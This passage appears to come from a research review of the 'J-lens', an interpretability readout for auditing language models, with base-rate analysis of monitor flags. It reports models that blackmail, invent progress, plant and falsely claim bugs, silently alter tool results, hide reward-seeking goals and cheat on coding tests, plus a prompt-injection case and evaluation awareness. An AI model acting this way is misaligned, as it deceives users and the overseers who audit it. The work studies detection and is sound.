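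The researchers tested whether the model avoided blackmail because it recognized the scenario as a test. They edited the model's middle layers to remove the J-lens vectors for "fake" and "fictional", which had appeared early in the prompt, and for similar words such as "benchmark". They then generated 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Most responses still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test wasn't the only reason the model behaved well.

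Nanda objects that the removal may work only by changing what the model writes. Deleting the same words from the output vocabulary might also reduce how often the model mentions the test.

The unmodified model's responses provide some evidence against this explanation. About 52 of the 180 didn't mention a test, and none of those included a blackmail attempt. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to the roughly 7% seen after the ablation, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 responses would be $0.926^{52} \approx 2\%$. Nanda also expects some real effect for this reason but considers the experiment confounded. The 52 responses aren't a random sample and may come mostly from the versions of the scenario least likely to lead to blackmail. A fairer comparison would block the same words in the output and leave the hidden states unchanged.

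### Readouts that suggested an explanation

The prompt-injection case is a better example of what the lens can contribute. A prompt injection is text, often in a web page or search result, written to manipulate a model that reads it. An auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability. From the transcript alone, the model seems to have been covering up bad news about its developer. But within the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack.

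Nanda was very impressed because he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. The explanation doesn't excuse the invented progress, but it gives an auditor something specific to test, for instance by supplying similar news from a source the model has reason to trust.

Several shorter cases come from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote "add". In another, the model replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so, and "hiding" and "secret" appeared around the tool call. The words fit the behavior, but in both cases the transcript already showed the misconduct. The examples also don't show how often "fake" or "secret" appears when nothing is wrong, which an overseer needs to know to interpret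 either word in a new transcript.

### Models trained to seek reward

The Anthropic researchers also examined two models that earlier teams had trained to misbehave. One catered to supposed biases in the reward models used in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and hid this from users. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the misaligned model.

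This is a difficult case, and Nanda rates it highly as a test of whether the lens can suggest what to look for. But training a model on a narrow subject may make it represent that subject all the time. A harmful goal that emerged during ordinary training might not leave such a constant trace. The researchers also knew which two words to count, while an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more common entries such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

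The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained first on documents that described ways of cheating, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens's top ten. They found many in the misaligned model, particularly when they forced its response to begin with "I", and almost none in a clean comparison model.

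The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating, so they are hard to interpret as a sign of intent. They may show that the model associates coding with the cheating it has read about, which is a useful warning about its training data.

### Checking the J-lens against natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, turn a hidden state $h$ into a description with a verbalizer $V$ and try to recover it from the description alone with a reconstructor $R$. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the training objective as

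$$\max_{V,R}\ \cos\big(R(V(h)),\,h\big).$$

This objective does not require the description to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "French" whenever a text was formal, and the reconstructor learned to treat "French" as a code for formality, the reconstruction could be excellent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related decoder whose descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same states. In Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), every measure improved early in training, but long training made some auditing results worse.

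The Anthropic researchers compared NLAs with the two-word J-lens score on audits of Opus 4.6. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions where the assistant's turn began (0.2%) as unspoken evaluation awareness. The J-lens score had an AUC of 0.853 on those 198 positions and 594 others. This AUC measures agreement with the NLA method, which is also imperfect and reads the same model, so the two could share errors. Nanda counts the agreement as some support for both.

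They also checked that the score changes as it should. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average on all eleven sets they tried, and the drop was significant on eight. But only ten of sixteen evaluations had a higher average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Such checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, a point that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes about the same kind of evidence for NLAs. That state could be a response to artificial-looking text rather than recognition of a test. An auditor also can't use a difference in averages to decide which individual responses to distrust.

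### An auditing agent with three kinds of readout

In the largest test of practical use, an AI investigator running on Opus 4.6 used readouts to assess 18 claims about what a model was representing in six transcripts. It could request a readout at any token. The readout came from a J-lens (the top 25 words at one layer), a sparse autoencoder or an NLA. A judge model scored each assessment out of ten, half for the correct answer and half for the quality of the evidence.

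The J-lens investigator did slightly better than the SAE investigator on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched the NLA investigator on four of the six transcripts, including the blackmail scenario, but scored clearly lower on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9).

In the first of these, a reward function favored even numbers, a user asked for an odd number, and the model answered 42. The investigator had to decide whether the model knew it had satisfied a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the investigator called the evidence weak. In the second, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian that early, so the investigator rejected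 the claim.

These scores are hard to interpret because the answers counted as correct came from the earlier NLA study. If the NLA was wrong about the user's nationality, the J-lens investigator lost points for being right. One could test the nationality claim by replacing "vodka" with "wine" and checking whether the model still answers in Russian. The comparison also had no investigator that worked from the transcript alone, so we can't tell how many of the points depended on a readout.

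### How many flags are true

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of cases are bad, and a readout flags 70% of bad cases and 10% of good ones. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. The readout flags 70 of the bad ones and 990 of the good ones, so the share of flags that are true is

$$\frac{70}{70 + 990} \approx 6.6\%.$$

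A flagged case is more than six times as likely to be bad as a case picked at random, which is a good reason to look more closely. But about 14 out of 15 flagged cases are not bad, so a flag alone is not enough to support a finding.

An AUC alone doesn't determine these rates. For the comparison with NLAs, suppose the J-lens scores for positions the NLA flagged and positions it didn't flag follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.853, a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate would then catch about 58% of the flagged positions. Over all 94,000 positions, it would produce about 115 hits and 9,400 false alarms, so the NLA would have flagged only 1.2% of the positions above the threshold.

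The threshold matters even for a probe with a high AUC. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The study measured false alarms per turn and detections per run. If we treat both as rates per case and again assume that 1% of cases are bad, about 22% of flags are true at the looser threshold and 16% at the stricter one. Flags are less trustworthy at the stricter threshold because it removes two thirds of the detections but only half of the false alarms.

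Searching many places for a suspicious word makes false alarms more likely. If "fake" ranks highly by accident at one position in a thousand, independently of other positions, a transcript of 1,000 positions has a 63% chance of containing at least one such accident. A rule for raising an alarm must therefore be tested on whole innocent transcripts, with the same search over positions and layers that will be used in practice.

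A second method can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Another detector with the same rates, applied to the 1,060 flags in the first example, would keep 49 true flags and 99 false ones, so a third of the remaining flags would be true. The errors of a J-lens and an NLA that read the same hidden state are unlikely to be this independent. Checking the flagged cases with a changed prompt or an intervention would provide a different kind of evidence.

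### What a clean readout is worth

Both the Anthropic researchers and Nanda recommend the J-lens for finding things worth investigating. It needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so it can select transcripts for review with little extra compute. Nanda would run it early in an investigation, when an auditor is still exploring.

Neither judgment supports using the lens to clear a model. The researchers are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Well-practised behaviour may bypass it, as line breaking seems to, and a plan may depend on a concept that has no single token. Nanda adds that language-based readouts may work less well on models that reason in vectors.

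As the first example shows, a clean result, meaning no flag, can be weak evidence that a case is good. The readout doesn't flag 30 of the 100 bad cases or 8,910 of the good ones, so an unflagged case still has a 0.34% chance of being bad, down from 1%. If other evidence had already led an auditor to put the chance at 50%, a clean result would lower it only to 25%.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) relies on this kind of negative evidence. The researchers trained a model to accept false statements in its prompt, then tested whether it believed them or had only learned to play along. They counted words related to falsity in the J-lens readout, found no sign that the model considered the statements false, and treated the low count as evidence of belief. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same words appear when the model clearly rejects a statement.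 If they appear in 95% of such cases, their absence is informative. If they appear in only 20%, a model that was playing along would usually produce a low count too.
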